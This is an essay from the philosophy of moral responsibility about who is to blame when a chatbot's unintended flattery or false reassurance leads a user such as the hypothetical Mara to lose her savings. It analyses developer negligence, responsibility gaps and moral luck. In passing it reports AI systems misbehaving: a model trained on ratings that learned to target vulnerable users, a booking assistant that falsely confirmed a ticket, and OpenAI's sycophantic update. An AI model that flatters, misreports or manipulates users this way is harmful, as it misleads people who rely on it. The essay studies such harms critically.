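In the strong version, the signals overturn Plum's values all at once. De Marco applies a condition of Mele's, under which a person is not directly responsible for an act if four things are all true. First, for years his values ruled out even wanting to do such a thing. Second, he was responsible for having those values. Third, a very recent change, which bypassed his capacities and to which he didn't consent, suddenly made the act attractive. Fourth, the change left him either unable to do otherwise, given how he now saw things, or able to do so only because of other values it had also given him. This Plum has an excuse that an ordinary person in a deterministic world lacks, because determinism doesn't suddenly overturn people's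 values.

In the weak version, the signals work like a provoking remark from a friend. They prompt a thought, and Plum responds to it using his own capacities. De Marco thinks this Plum is responsible, and would still be responsible if a manipulator had sent the signals. De Marco doubts that this is a hard line. So Liu's dilemma works only if we imagine the strong version for one half and the weak version for the other.

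In both versions, the manipulator's intention makes no difference to De Marco's answer. This seems right at least for the strong version, in which the change leaves nothing of Plum's old values. It is hard to believe that he would be guilty of murder just because the machine had arisen by chance. De Marco doesn't claim to have shown that bypassing views are better overall, and Ernie remains a problem for them. He also mentions that Deery and Nahmias's manipulator-focused account can excuse victims in some cases that involve no manipulator.

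Intention may still matter indirectly, because someone who wants a result will usually try again if his first attempt fails. If Mara had resisted the adviser's first pitch in version C, he would have thought of another. This persistence left her fewer chances to keep her savings. A randomly signalling machine wouldn't persist like this, but a chatbot might, even without intending anything, if its training had rewarded whatever finally settled users' doubts.

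### From reprogramming to reassurance

Mara had the same values the morning after her conversation as she had the day before. She was already thinking about investing, so the reply didn't make a previously unthinkable option attractive. Three of Mele's four conditions therefore fail for her, and the remaining one, about being responsible for such long-standing values, has nothing to apply to.

She is much more like Mele's character Carl, who has promised himself not to snack for six months. Every day he has a few medium-strength urges to snack, and he can always resist them. Suppose a manipulator gives him one such urge a day by flashing subliminal messages at him, and he gives in to it about 5% of the time. Mele finds it implausible that Carl is responsible for eating when the urge arises naturally but not when the manipulator causes it. De Marco compares such weak influences with marketing,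 product design and nudges (small changes to how a choice is presented). We don't think shoppers lose responsibility for their purchases because of how a supermarket arranges its shelves.

Many cases fall between Carl and the strongly influenced Plum. Influences differ in how many attitudes they change, how central those attitudes are, and how good an opportunity they leave to reconsider. De Marco suggests that responsibility can decrease by degrees across this range. But someone who has had a fair chance to get rid of an implanted attitude, learn to resist it or fit it in with her other values may be responsible for acting on it later. If Mara had waited a month before paying her friend, she would have had such a chance.

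The hardest case for De Marco is a lifetime of weak influences that all push the same way. Suppose a manipulator nudges Plum thousands of times, until he kills White. De Marco isn't sure what people will say about this case. We can describe Plum as a man whom someone steered into murder, or as a man who made a long series of choices, each under his own control. Someone who talks to a companion chatbot every evening for two years is in a similar position, and we can learn little about her case from one weak reply. If the influences come so fast that she never has a chance to step back, she is further up the range on De Marco's view.

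The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy names Patrick Todd and Todd Long as two of the few philosophers who have connected ordinary manipulation with the extreme kind. Todd argued in 2011 that opponents of compatibilism had been claiming more than they needed to. They need only claim that manipulation makes a person less blameworthy, because compatibilists would then have to explain why determinism doesn't do the same. This version is easier to connect with everyday life, since many people would say that flattery reduces responsibility but few would say that it removes it.

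Long describes "information manipulation", in which a person reasons normally from information that someone else has tampered with. This is much closer to what happens between a chatbot and its user, and it moves the discussion from the user's control to the user's knowledge. When the booking assistant in Williams and colleagues' simulation falsely told a traveller that her ticket had gone through, nothing was wrong with her reasoning.

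Sarah Buss goes further in *Valuing Autonomy and Respecting Persons* (2005). She argues that people who have been manipulated or deceived still make up their own minds by weighing the considerations as they see them. Everyone decides under influences they didn't choose and may not know about. If such influences meant that our choices weren't our own, hardly any of them would be. Manipulation may still be wrong, in her view, but not because it takes away the victim's power to govern herself.

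This is a good reason not to treat Mara as if she had no choice. But she isn't necessarily fully to blame just because she could still choose. John chose to press the button that started Mary's treadmill, but he had an excuse if he thought it was a light switch. If Mara has an excuse, it is probably more like John's than Plum's.

### What could reduce a user's blame

The traveller is the clearest example of someone whose false belief isn't her fault. If she had promised to take her mother to hospital and they missed the appointment because there was no ticket, she would have done nothing wrong. She couldn't see the booking tool fail, and people normally accept a confirmation. Mara has a weaker claim to be blameless. She believed the restaurant was sound because she thought the assistant was in a position to say so, but she knew she hadn't given it the accounts. She might not have known how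 chatbots learn to sound confident, and that ignorance is easy to forgive.

An influence can also weaken someone's reasoning without causing any particular false belief. The assistant told Mara that she had clearly thought the decision through, and that kind of reassurance tends to stop people from thinking further. She probably deserves slightly less blame as a result, but only slightly, because she could still have waited a day or asked someone else. She would deserve much less if she had been in the middle of a manic episode and the assistant had spent weeks agreeing with her plans.

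Pressure works differently again, because it makes the right thing harder for a person to do even if she understands her situation perfectly. Martin and Cushman (2016), studying the psychology of punishment, note that people condemn coerced agents less for the outcomes they cause. Mara can't use this excuse, because the assistant didn't threaten her or keep asking, and nothing would have happened to her if she had closed the window. A user whose companion app begs her not to leave has a better excuse, though how good it is depends on whether a reasonable person in her position would have given in.

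A user's vulnerability also affects her responsibility, and the model trained by Williams and colleagues learned to target vulnerable users. Someone who is lonely, dependent or very easily led has to work harder than other people to resist the same sentence, so Montminy and Tinney's point about difficulty applies to her. She has this excuse whether or not anyone at the company set out to exploit her. Mara was only undecided, which is a fairly mild weakness. People who know their own weaknesses can sometimes be expected to plan around them. For example, a man who knows he can't judge investments has more reason to ask an accountant.

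All four excuses depend on the user's situation and state of mind. None requires a manipulator, which fits De Marco's treatment of the machine.

### What keeps a user to blame

Ignoring a warning weakens a user's excuse, but how much depends on the warning. A line at the bottom of the screen saying that the chatbot can make mistakes appears under good and bad advice alike, and most people stop noticing it. Knowing that a reply came from an AI didn't protect people from flattery in Cheng and colleagues' experiments either. Ignoring a general notice should therefore count only slightly against Mara. If the assistant had told her that it hadn't seen the restaurant's accounts and couldn't judge the investment, she would have had little excuse for relying on its opinion.

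Users can also be careless in relying on an AI system even when nothing has warned them. How much checking we can expect depends on what is at stake and how easy it is to check. A user doesn't need to check a chatbot's soup recipe with anyone else. The weakest point in Mara's defence is that she was about to spend all her savings and could have got the accounts by messaging her friend. She may be to blame for her own ignorance, as John might have been if he had thrown away the instruction booklet.

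But the reply itself discouraged her from checking. If a chatbot causes a user's carelessness, it seems unfair to blame her as though the carelessness were entirely her own. A user who was about to ask for the accounts when the assistant told her there was no need has a much better excuse than one who never checks anything software tells her, although both failed to look at the same documents.

Some harmful acts are so obviously wrong that advice to commit them makes almost no difference to the user's responsibility. If a chatbot therapist encourages a user to steal and he does, he can't claim he thought stealing was fine. The encouragement might explain why he found the nerve, but it doesn't give him the kind of false belief that would excuse him, unless he was so ill or deluded that he no longer understood what he was doing. Investing in a restaurant isn't obviously wrong, so this reasoning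 doesn't apply to Mara as long as the money is hers.

### Her own money and her sister's

Suppose again that $10,000 of the money belonged to Mara's sister and $30,000 to Mara. Blaming Mara for losing the $30,000 is slightly odd. She was imprudent, but she didn't wrong anyone by risking her own savings, unless people can have duties to themselves. For that money, the question of her responsibility is whether she should bear the loss herself or has a fair complaint against someone else. She can have a serious complaint even if she was somewhat careless.

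She owes her sister an explanation for the $10,000, and how far the assistant's reassurance excuses her depends on what she did wrong. If her sister had told her to invest the money as she thought best, her only possible wrong was carelessness, which the reassurance helps explain. If her sister had asked her to keep it safe, putting it into a restaurant was wrong even if the restaurant had been an excellent business. The reassurance hardly excuses that, because it was about the restaurant and gave her no reason to think the money was hers to risk.

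The same influence can therefore largely excuse a person for one part of what she did and leave her fully to blame for another. Assigning a single figure to Mara's responsibility would be a mistake, even before anyone compares her share with the company's.

### How people judge someone who was influenced

Psychologists have tested whether people blame someone less for an act that a third party intended him to commit. Phillips and Shaw, in *Manipulating morality* (2015), asked 78 American adults to read about a food shortage in which hungry industrial workers raid a nearby village, steal food and kill innocent people. In one version, the government had caused the shortage so that the workers would attack. In the other, it had caused the shortage by mistake. The workers knew of no plan in either version.

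Participants agreed less that the workers should be blamed when the government had intended the attack. The average rating was 4.35 compared with 5.32, a medium-sized effect of 0.62 standard deviations. In a second study, with 334 people, the government always plotted an attack, but the workers raided either the intended village or a different one. Participants blamed the workers slightly less when they raided the intended village (3.89 compared with 4.27, or 0.22 standard deviations). They blamed the government about equally in both versions.

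Phillips and Shaw tested whether participants blamed the workers less because a guiltier government left less blame for them, first with 189 people and then with 405 more, using four different stories. The lower blame was explained by how far participants thought the third party had *made* the others act, not by how wrong they thought the third party was. In a last study with 300 people, participants didn't think that the situation itself, such as the lack of food, had pushed the workers any harder when someone had created it deliberately. They seem to have thought that whoever created the situation was controlling the workers from a distance.

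Murray and Lombrozo (2017), in *Effects of Manipulation on Attributions of Causation, Free Will, and Moral Responsibility*, tested which part of manipulation has this effect. They ran seven experiments, each with 480 people in the United States. In one of their six stories, something falls from a skyscraper into a businessman's coffee outside a café. He jumps up, and the table knocks over another man, who dies. In the first experiment, either a pigeon accidentally drops a nut into the coffee, or a tourist drops in a drug, knowing it will give the businessman a desperate desire to kill. When the influenced person meant to kill, his average responsibility rating on a seven-point scale fell from 5.74 with an accidental, non-human cause to 3.52 with a manipulator. The ratings combine answers about moral responsibility, blame, free will and causation.

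The other six experiments added one feature of the influencer at a time.

| Feature added to the influencer | Influenced person's rating without it | With it | Reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Being human, acting by accident | 2.77 | 2.75 | No |
| Acting on purpose, without foreseeing the effect | 3.96 | 3.63 | No |
| Foreseeing the other person's action | 3.92 | 4.20 | No |
| Intending the other person's action | 5.83 | 5.47 | Yes |
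| Intending the death as well | 5.44 | 4.87 | Yes |
| Bypassing the other person's reasoning | 5.42 | 3.63 | Yes |

The ratings can be compared within a row but not between rows, because the influenced person's behavior also differed from row to row. For example, he acted by accident in the first row and meant to kill in the last three.

Whether the influencer intended the other person's action had a small effect on that person's ratings, accounting for about 2% of the variation that the other factors left unexplained. Bypassing his reasoning with a drug or a subliminal signal accounted for about 13%. Murray and Lombrozo also found that the influencer's ratings fell when the influenced person intended the death himself, although he couldn't have caused anything the influencer did earlier. So part of the effect of intention may have little to do with manipulation and may just occur when two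 people in the same story want the same result. The influencer lowered the other person's rating much more than the other person lowered the influencer's only in the experiments with bypassing.

### What this suggests about chatbots

If people blame someone less because a third party intended his action, as a simple reading of the results suggests, they should blame a user slightly more when the same influence comes from an AI system with no intentions. Murray and Lombrozo describe an earlier study by Adam Feltz with a similar result, in which a brain tumour that changed someone's behaviour reduced his responsibility in people's eyes less than an intentional manipulator did.

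But intention had much less effect than bypassing. In Murray and Lombrozo's studies, whoever bypassed a person's reasoning always did it on purpose, so the experiments don't show what people think about unintended bypassing, such as a chatbot wearing down someone's judgment over months. The nearest comparison for Mara is with the people who were influenced without having their reasoning bypassed. Participants still held those people quite responsible.

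Some of the non-human causes in the stories were robots, but none of them gave advice. Readers might also treat a chatbot as though it had intentions, whether or not it does, because it talks like a person. And every outcome in Murray and Lombrozo's stories was a death, usually one that the influenced person foresaw or wanted, whereas someone who trusts bad advice about a restaurant hasn't chosen any harm. We can therefore learn very little from the experiments about innocent mistakes, which are probably the most common way for chatbots to mislead people.

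Another limit is that both teams recruited their participants online in the United States. Phillips and Shaw kept every participant, but Murray and Lombrozo excluded about a quarter of theirs, mostly for failing simple questions about the story, leaving an answer blank or sharing an IP address with someone else.

### Whether these judgments are evidence of what is right

If better experiments showed that people do blame users more when nobody intended the influence, that judgment might still be either right or mistaken.

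Phillips and Shaw's first study gives some reason to suspect that participants were mistaken to blame the manipulated workers less. The workers were equally hungry in both versions, heard the same news and killed the same innocent people. It is hard to see how a plot they knew nothing about could make them better people, or make it harder for them not to kill. A defender of manipulator-focused views could answer that participants correctly noticed that someone was using the workers as instruments. That is a good reason to blame the government more, but it is less clear why it should reduce the workers' blame, and participants didn't think the situation put more pressure on the workers in the version with the plot.

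Murray and Lombrozo offer a more charitable explanation. Someone who intends an outcome tends to bring it about even when circumstances change, so the outcome depends less on anyone else's choice. Participants may have been responding to this. If so, their judgment is reasonable, but it doesn't support blaming chatbot users more in every case. Whether a user deserves more blame would depend on how persistently the system would have pushed.

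Surveys can test predictions about people's judgments, such as a philosopher's claim that everybody finds Plum innocent. Klenk worries that existing analyses of manipulation may reflect the intuitions of a small group of Western philosophers, and thinks surveys could bring in a wider range of people. But he doubts surveys can settle much if manipulation turns out to be a technical concept that takes some expertise to apply.

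People also don't seem to have one fixed rule for using facts about intentions. *Mental states* (Kupfer et al., 2026) argues that people look for such facts when the benefits of knowing them outweigh the effort and social risks, and weigh them differently depending on the case. Signs that a harm was unintentional count for more when a relative caused it than when a stranger did. Legal systems and cultures also differ in how they weigh intentions. An average from one group of online participants can't establish which of these weightings is correct.

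The judgments may still affect what happens to real users. Phillips and Shaw suggest that jurors may be harsher on a defendant if the police accidentally created the temptation to commit the crime than if they set it as a trap. Similarly, a person who harms someone after months of encouragement from a chatbot might get less sympathy than the victim of a human manipulator, even if the same words affected both people in the same way.

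## What makes a developer responsible for manipulation it did not intend

Even a complete excuse for Mara would not show that anyone at the company was to blame. A well-known argument about learning machines implies that perhaps nobody is to blame, because their builders can neither control nor predict the machines' behavior.

### The responsibility gap argument

Andreas Matthias, in *The responsibility gap* (2004), begins with ordinary machines. We hold the person who lit a candle responsible if it burns a house down, but we hold the manufacturer responsible if the candle explodes, because nobody expects candles to explode. With a machine's instructions, written or not, the operator knows what to expect and so has control over it.

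Matthias then imagines a lift that learns an office tower's traffic patterns. One day it leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer's program was sound, but the lift had adjusted its own settings since leaving the factory.

1. A person is responsible for what a machine does only if she has enough control over its behaviour and can foresee it.
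2. The makers and users of a learning machine can't control or foresee its specific behaviour, which depends on what it learns from its surroundings.
3. So the makers and users aren't responsible for that behaviour.
4. The machine isn't responsible either.
5. So nobody is.

Matthias thinks society can't do without learning machines and must therefore deal with the gap in its moral practice and its laws. Robert Sparrow, in *Killer Robots* (2007), instead argues that it would be wrong to use autonomous weapons if nobody can answer for the deaths they cause, because someone must be able to answer for every death in war. He accepts that negligent programmers are responsible for what their weapons do. But he thinks that blaming careful programmers would be like blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home, and that a commander doesn't control a weapon that chooses its own targets.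 Similar reasoning about chatbots would imply that companies shouldn't let them advise people on their savings.

### Whether developers lack control and foresight

Zoë Porter's doctoral thesis, *Moral responsibility for unforeseen harms caused by autonomous systems* (2021), tests the second step in detail. Anyone who hands a task to a machine gives up direct control over it, but Porter thinks indirect control can be enough for responsibility. Designers still decide what the system is for, how it pursues that purpose and what limits it has.

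Developers have the least control when behaviour emerges from a combination of events that nobody expected. In one of Porter's examples, a care-home robot helps residents stand up and adapts to their preferences. When a resident expresses his preferences in an unusual way while someone is mowing the lawn outside, the robot wrenches his shoulders and wrists. The designers never meant it to respond to lawnmowers. An undetected design error is different because the machine's behaviour still reflects the designers' reasoning, however poor. Porter concludes that people sometimes lack the control and knowledge that responsibility normally requires, but that writers on the responsibility gap tend to overstate how often this happens.

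Version A is a little like the lawnmower case. In version B, the engineers chose to train on users' ratings and could have given those ratings less weight. If the assistant changes only when the company releases an update, staff can test each update first, which Matthias's lift manufacturer could not do.

Two of Matthias's footnotes weaken his argument about foresight. In one, he grants that a manufacturer can predict its lifts' performance statistically, but he dismisses this because a statistic doesn't guarantee that a particular lift won't go wrong. That is true, but people can be responsible for a risk without knowing which case will go wrong. A driver who runs red lights is responsible for the risk she creates even though she has no idea whom she will hit. In the other, he says the manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts without advertising their dangers properly. He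 treats this as a separate point, but it is close to Mara's main complaint, that the company offered her an assistant that sounded sure and gave her no useful warning.

### Tracing responsibility to earlier decisions

Philosophers use the term "tracing" for holding someone responsible for a harm because of something they did earlier. For example, John, who started Mary's treadmill, might be to blame for her broken arm because he had earlier thrown away the instructions. Porter applies tracing to the decision to delegate a task to a machine. She holds that what the system does is attributable to everyone who makes that decision, including the people who design and approve the system and the person who uses it, even if they no longer control it.

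She treats blameworthiness as a separate question. Developers are blameworthy if they were negligent, or if their purpose in handing over the task didn't morally justify the risk. On this strict standard, a company that tested its assistant carefully could still be to blame if it had trained on ratings only to make the product more popular.

Tracing works only if something was wrong with the earlier decision, or if there was at least something that the people who made it should have considered. The first engineers to train a chatbot on thumbs-up ratings may have had no reason to expect trouble. An engineer who does the same after the experiments by Williams and colleagues has much less excuse.

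### Answering for harm without being at fault

Maximilian Kiener argues in *AI and Responsibility* (2024) that harm from AI usually leaves too many people responsible. By responsibility he means answerability, a duty to explain and justify one's conduct to those it harmed. On his view, a person who caused or contributed to a harm is answerable for it if she had an obligation to guard against that kind of harm, even if she did nothing wrong.

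His main example, from Bernard Williams, is a careful lorry driver who runs over and kills a child through bad luck. The driver isn't to blame, but it would be appalling if he told the parents that the death had nothing to do with him. They can demand to hear what happened, and he owes them at least an acknowledgement that he was involved.

Kiener extends this to harms with several causes. Carol designs software for a self-driving car that sometimes mistakes a brief gap in fog for clear weather and speeds up. Dan, the car's owner, fits fuel-efficient tyres that grip badly on wet roads. Neither the software nor the tyres would have caused a crash alone, but together they do. Carol and Dan must both answer for the whole crash, because a person's responsibility doesn't shrink when others are also responsible. By the same reasoning, the engineers, testers and managers behind Mara's assistant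 might all owe her an answer.

Kiener admits that nobody can hold so many people answerable in practice, and that picking out a few would be arbitrary. He suggests that someone suitable could volunteer. For example, a company could name an executive to answer to users when its assistant misleads them.

David Shoemaker denies that the lorry driver is answerable, because the accident doesn't reflect any judgment of his. Kiener's view is also harder to apply to conversation than to cars, because everyone agrees that carmakers must guard against hitting pedestrians, but people disagree about whether a chatbot company must guard against sounding too encouraging. Even a sincere explanation also wouldn't return Mara's $40,000.

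Luciano Floridi goes further than Kiener. As *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026) explains, he assigns full moral responsibility by default to everyone whose actions contributed to a harmful outcome, whatever they intended. The default can be overridden. The paper points out that a toolmaker who contributed to a harm is harder to blame if she couldn't foresee or prevent it.

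### What gap might remain

*Responsibility gaps*, an overview of the debate, defines a gap as a mismatch between how much responsibility we can assign under our theories and how much we intuitively think there should be. By that definition, version A may not contain a gap. Nobody at the company could have known about Mara's grandmother, but few people would insist that someone must be to blame for mentioning a kitchen. Matthias gives the example of a technician who loses a remotely controlled vehicle in a sandstorm on Mars, a case in which we blame nobody and share the cost.

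The philosopher John Danaher thinks that responsibility gaps "might sometimes be a good thing", according to The Irish Times (2023). Holding people to account can encourage an unhealthy fixation on punishment, and it seems unfair when someone had to choose between two similarly bad options. Neither reason helps the company much in version B, where it could have tested the assistant without facing such a choice.

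*Towards Requirements Engineering for GenAI-Enabled Software* (2025) distinguishes gaps in four kinds of responsibility: culpability, moral accountability, public accountability and active responsibility. In version A, nobody is culpable, but the company can still explain to Mara how the reply came about, report the case to a regulator and look for ways to prevent similar ones.

Sparrow and Porter both think that present AI systems aren't responsible for what they do, which would rule out filling the gap by blaming the assistant. Sparrow argues that docking a robot's wages, locking it up or giving it electric shocks would be punishment only if the robot suffered in a way that could move us to sympathy or remorse, and he doubts that machines ever will. Porter replies that whether someone is responsible is a separate question from how to punish them. She thinks present systems aren't responsible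 because they aren't moral agents, and she leaves open that future ones might be. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) takes the minority view, on practical grounds, that it would be useful to have ways of holding an AI system itself accountable, especially if it has no identifiable owner. But Mara's assistant has an owner, and the assistant has no money to repay her with.

### Evidence for each grade of fault

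How much the company is at fault in version B depends on what its staff wanted, knew and ignored. Most of the evidence for this is in the company's own records.

The training signal would be the clearest evidence of purpose. If the engineers had rewarded the assistant whenever a user went ahead with an investment, they would have been aiming to get users to invest, whatever they told the public. Rewarding users' approval is weaker evidence, since people also approve of good advice.

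To show knowledge, Mara would need something like repeated test results in which the assistant talked hesitant people into bad investments, or so many similar complaints that the staff could be practically certain it would happen again. It isn't enough that the company knew someone would lose money after using its product. Railway companies know that some passengers will fall on the stairs, but whether we blame them for a fall depends on what they knew about the stairs and whether they could have made them safer.

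The evidence of recklessness is usually a warning that someone overruled. Suppose a tester writes that the assistant seems to push nervous savers towards risky decisions, and a manager accepts that this is probably true but releases the assistant anyway to meet a deadline. The tester's message shows that the manager was aware of the risk, and the deadline is a poor reason for taking it. A vaguer warning, such as the expert testers' remark that OpenAI's sycophantic update felt slightly off, is weaker evidence.

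Whether OpenAI was negligent in approving that update without testing it for sycophancy depends on what a reasonable developer would have tested for in early 2025. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) argues that developers probably owe more care than ordinary users because they are experts, and that they could cite professional standards and voluntary ethics guides in their defence. But following common practice would be a weak defence if every company had neglected the same cheap test.

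A company's fault can also grow over time. Suppose it receives complaints in March but leaves the assistant unchanged until September because reassured users keep paying. It then wrongs a user who loses money in June more than one who lost money in February, even if both read identical replies. OpenAI began withdrawing its update within days, so it is hard to fault it for this kind of delay.

If companies could be blamed only for manipulation they knew about or recklessly risked, they could protect themselves by never testing. Blaming them for negligence too removes that advantage, at least when they had reason to test. Mara would need even less evidence to hold the company answerable in Kiener's sense. She would have to show only that the assistant contributed to her loss and that the company had an obligation to guard against such losses.

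### Foreseeing a kind of harm

Nobody at the company could have predicted Mara's conversation. If responsibility required that, no manufacturer would be responsible for an accident. It depends instead on whether the company could have foreseen that kind of harm, and the kind can't be too general. Any engineer can foresee that "someone may come to harm", but she can't work out what to do from that alone.

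A useful description is narrow enough to suggest a precaution. A good example is "Users who sound unsure get more reassurance than the facts support, and some of them act on it." An engineer with this description can write a thousand test conversations with hesitant and decided users and compare the replies. No such test exists for the kitchen in version A. The company could prevent such accidents only by removing nearly every image from the assistant's language.

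Because of published research, a developer who trains on ratings should now consider the risk that its assistant manipulates users. The experiments by Williams and colleagues, OpenAI's account of its update and the study by Cheng and colleagues give the developer good reason to check whether its assistant misleads investors, although they don't show that any given assistant does.

The Blog of the APA's *Black Boxes, Clear Duties* (2025) argues that companies can no longer deflect blame by saying that a model learned something they hadn't programmed. It borrows the philosopher Torsten Wilholt's distinction between conscious ignorance, which covers what we know we don't know, and opaque ignorance, which covers what we can't yet imagine. Researchers can design tests for what falls under conscious ignorance. Each published finding moves something from opaque to conscious ignorance, and a company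 that then doesn't look for it has a weaker excuse.

How much of this research we can expect a developer to have read depends on who the developer is. A large laboratory employs people who follow it. Two people who adapt a free model for a budgeting app may never have heard of sycophancy, but they should probably learn about it before their app advises anyone on savings.

### Whether indifference is itself the fault

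The discussion so far treats the company's failure as a failure to prevent harm. Klenk's indifference account suggests another possibility, because *Manipulation, injustice, and technology* calls manipulation a kind of negligence in revealing reasons to others. Even a careful planner can be negligent in this sense. Klenk's example is Iago, who plans everything with great care and is negligent only about whether his methods show Othello any genuine reasons.

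In his 2024 paper on generative AI, Klenk considers someone who ends up with a manipulative website through automated A/B testing. He says we can describe her as acting manipulatively, because she was indifferent or careless about the quality of her influence.

If this is right, the company in version B did something wrong even if every restaurant its users invested in succeeded. It let approval determine how the assistant would talk to people and never checked whether approval was related to good reasons. This matches the feeling that Mara could complain about the reply before she lost any money.

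Engineers who care about users can still build a training process that doesn't account for users' interests. They may have believed that good ratings meant good advice. If they had no reason to doubt this, it seems unfair to blame them for indifference. A cynical company may test its assistant thoroughly in case a regulator asks, and so give its users better advice even though its staff have a worse attitude.

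Indifference therefore seems best treated as a form of negligence. A company is at fault when it had reason to check how its assistant was influencing people and didn't bother to. It owed users that check, and its indifference makes the failure worse and may explain it.

### How much checking is enough

No company can test for everything, so someone has to decide when it has done enough. The Learned Hand formula, named after the American judge who proposed it in 1947, compares the burden of a precaution, *B*, with the probability of a loss, *P*, multiplied by its size, *L*. A person is negligent if she leaves out a precaution when

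*B* < *P* × *L*

When a precaution would remove only part of the risk, we count only the loss it would prevent.

Suppose an assistant has 2 million users, and each year 1 in 100,000 of them loses $50,000 because the assistant reassured them without justification. That is 20 people and an expected loss of $1 million a year. The company could run one of two yearly tests and fix any problems it finds, or it could make the assistant say when it hasn't seen a business's accounts.

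| Precaution | Yearly cost | Share of losses prevented | Loss prevented | Owed under the formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger test | $400,000 | One half | $500,000 | Yes |
| Weaker test | $400,000 | One quarter | $250,000 | No |
| Statement about the accounts | $20,000 | One twentieth | $50,000 | Yes |

The order of the tests also matters. Once the company has run the stronger test, only $500,000 of expected loss remains. A second test that cost $400,000 and prevented half of that loss would save $250,000, so the formula wouldn't require it.

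The answers depend heavily on numbers that the company may not have. If 32 people a year were losing their savings instead of 20, the expected loss would be $1.6 million, and the weaker test would prevent losses equal to its cost. The company would find it hard to tell whether 20 or 32 of its 2 million users were losing their savings each year without a serious investigation, which also costs money.

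Another objection is that the formula treats a dollar taken from a large company as equal to a dollar taken from someone who has nothing else. The weaker test costs 20 cents per user and would save five people a year from losing $50,000 each. The total savings are smaller than the cost, but many users would probably accept a 20-cent price rise to prevent these losses, and someone who cares about fairness may think the company should run the test anyway.

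Some losses also have no obvious price. Someone may lose a marriage or their life because a chatbot encouraged a delusion. And the formula gives no weight to people who were misled but happened to do well, although they may have a fair complaint about how the assistant treated them.

*The AI Criminal Mastermind* notes that scholars dispute this way of defining negligence. The paper warns that developers may claim benefits so large that even serious risks seem small by comparison. It objects to letting developers predict the benefits with confidence while arguing that nobody could have predicted the harm.

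Still, anyone who thinks a company can reasonably stop testing at some point needs a way to compare costs with risks. The formula is most convincing when it shows that a company left out a cheap precaution, such as the statement about the accounts, and much less convincing as an excuse for leaving out an expensive one, because the excuse relies on the company's own estimates.

### Many hands

In a large company, one team may choose the training signal, another add memory, a third write the tests, and an executive approve the release. When so many people contribute to an outcome, it may be impossible to tell what each of them added. Dennis Thompson named this the problem of many hands in 1980. OpenAI's update, which combined several changes, is an example.

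Porter discusses several versions of the problem. If we can't find out who did what, responsibility is obscure, but Helen Nissenbaum argued that this doesn't make it absent. A small causal contribution doesn't always mean little responsibility, either. For example, a manager who could have changed the release procedure may deserve more blame than the engineer who wrote the faulty code.

Ibo van de Poel describes a harder version, in which the group knows something that no single member does. One engineer at Mara's company might know that hesitant users rate reassurance highly, while a colleague knows that many users ask about investments. Neither has reason to worry, but anyone who knew both facts would. Porter answers that each person can still be partly responsible, for her own contribution. That seems right, but in this case each person may have done nothing wrong. The fault then lies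 with whoever was supposed to bring the information together, or with the people who decided that nobody needed to.

*Excuses, Excuses* (2025) reports evidence that developers feel responsible for more than their role, but lack a strong community to examine their choices and often work in places that make it hard to act on their values. An engineer who reports a concern to the right person has probably met most of her responsibility, but a company that gives her nobody to report to is harder to excuse.

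The same division of knowledge arises between companies. Suppose the maker of a budgeting app licenses the assistant and offers it to nervous savers. The developer may know that the model tends to reassure people too much but not who will use it, while the app maker knows its users but is unaware of the tendency. Sparrow thinks that if manufacturers make a weapon's limits clear to its buyers, responsibility passes to whoever deploys it anyway. For the same to hold for a chatbot, the developer would have to describe the tendency specifically enough for the app maker to act on it, and a general warning that the model may make mistakes wouldn't be enough. The app maker would also have to test the assistant on its intended users.

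### What developers have promised

Several large developers have said publicly that their models shouldn't manipulate people. OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, says they should not flatter users or steer them to serve the model's own agenda. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, says they should influence beliefs only by legitimate means, such as evidence and sound argument, and should not exploit psychological weaknesses. It also says they should not encourage engagement or reliance that isn't in the user's real interest.

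These documents describe the companies' aims, which a model may not meet. OpenAI's Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy when the company released its sycophantic update. Afterwards, OpenAI promised to consider stopping a release over problems with a model's behaviour, even when user ratings looked good. The system card it published with GPT-5 in August 2025 reported measuring less sycophancy than in GPT-4o.

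OpenAI and Google DeepMind treat manipulation differently in their frameworks for severe risks. In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from the categories tracked by its Preparedness Framework and said it would address it through its Model Spec and usage policies. Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025, but the addition covers models that someone could misuse to change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings, causing severe harm on a large scale. If an assistant's unintended tendency to manipulate users led twenty people to lose their savings, the harm would fall far below that threshold, so whether anyone looks for such a tendency depends on a company's routine tests before release.

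A public promise makes it harder for a company to say later that it never thought of the problem. If Mara's company had published a rule against unjustified reassurance, it would have shown that it foresaw this kind of harm, and she could ask what it did to check that the assistant followed the rule. But it would be perverse to hold a company less responsible because it had promised nothing. What a developer ought to know depends mainly on the research and its own product, which are the same whether or not it has published a rule.

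## Whether blame should depend on how the influence turned out

If Mara's restaurant had prospered, the company in version B would have been just as negligent for never testing how its assistant talks to hesitant people, but hardly anyone would have been angry with the company. Philosophers disagree about whether that difference in blame is fair.

### Two careless companies

In *Moral Luck*, Thomas Nagel describes a truck driver who neglected to have his brakes checked. If a child runs into the road and the truck can't stop in time, the driver will blame himself for the child's death. If no child appears, he has only a small lapse to blame himself for. His negligence is the same in both cases, and he has no control over whether a child appears.

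Nagel and Bernard Williams made this problem famous in a pair of papers in the 1970s. It arises from two beliefs that most people hold. The first, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Luck* (2004) calls the Control Principle, is that we can judge people morally for something only as far as it depends on what they control. This is why we stop blaming a woman for stepping on our toes when we learn that someone pushed her. The second is that the driver who kills a child is more to blame than the one who doesn't. These beliefs conflict because the two drivers differ only in their outcome luck, meaning the part of a result that lies outside a person's control.

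The same problem arises with chatbots. Suppose two companies, Alder and Birch, train identical assistants on users' ratings. Their staff know the same facts, and neither company tests for unjustified reassurance. Each assistant has 100,000 conversations. In one of its conversations, Alder's assistant reassures a woman like Mara, who invests her savings and loses them. Birch's assistant would have told her the same thing, but she never used it.

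### Blaming Alder more

Nagel gives a reason to take seriously our harsher judgment of people whose actions happen to turn out badly. Someone hurrying back to a baby she left in a running bath knows that if the baby has drowned, she has done something awful, and if it hasn't, she has only been careless. She can judge this before she knows the outcome, so her judgment isn't just a reaction to shock. An engineer at Alder could have reasoned the same way on the day of the release.

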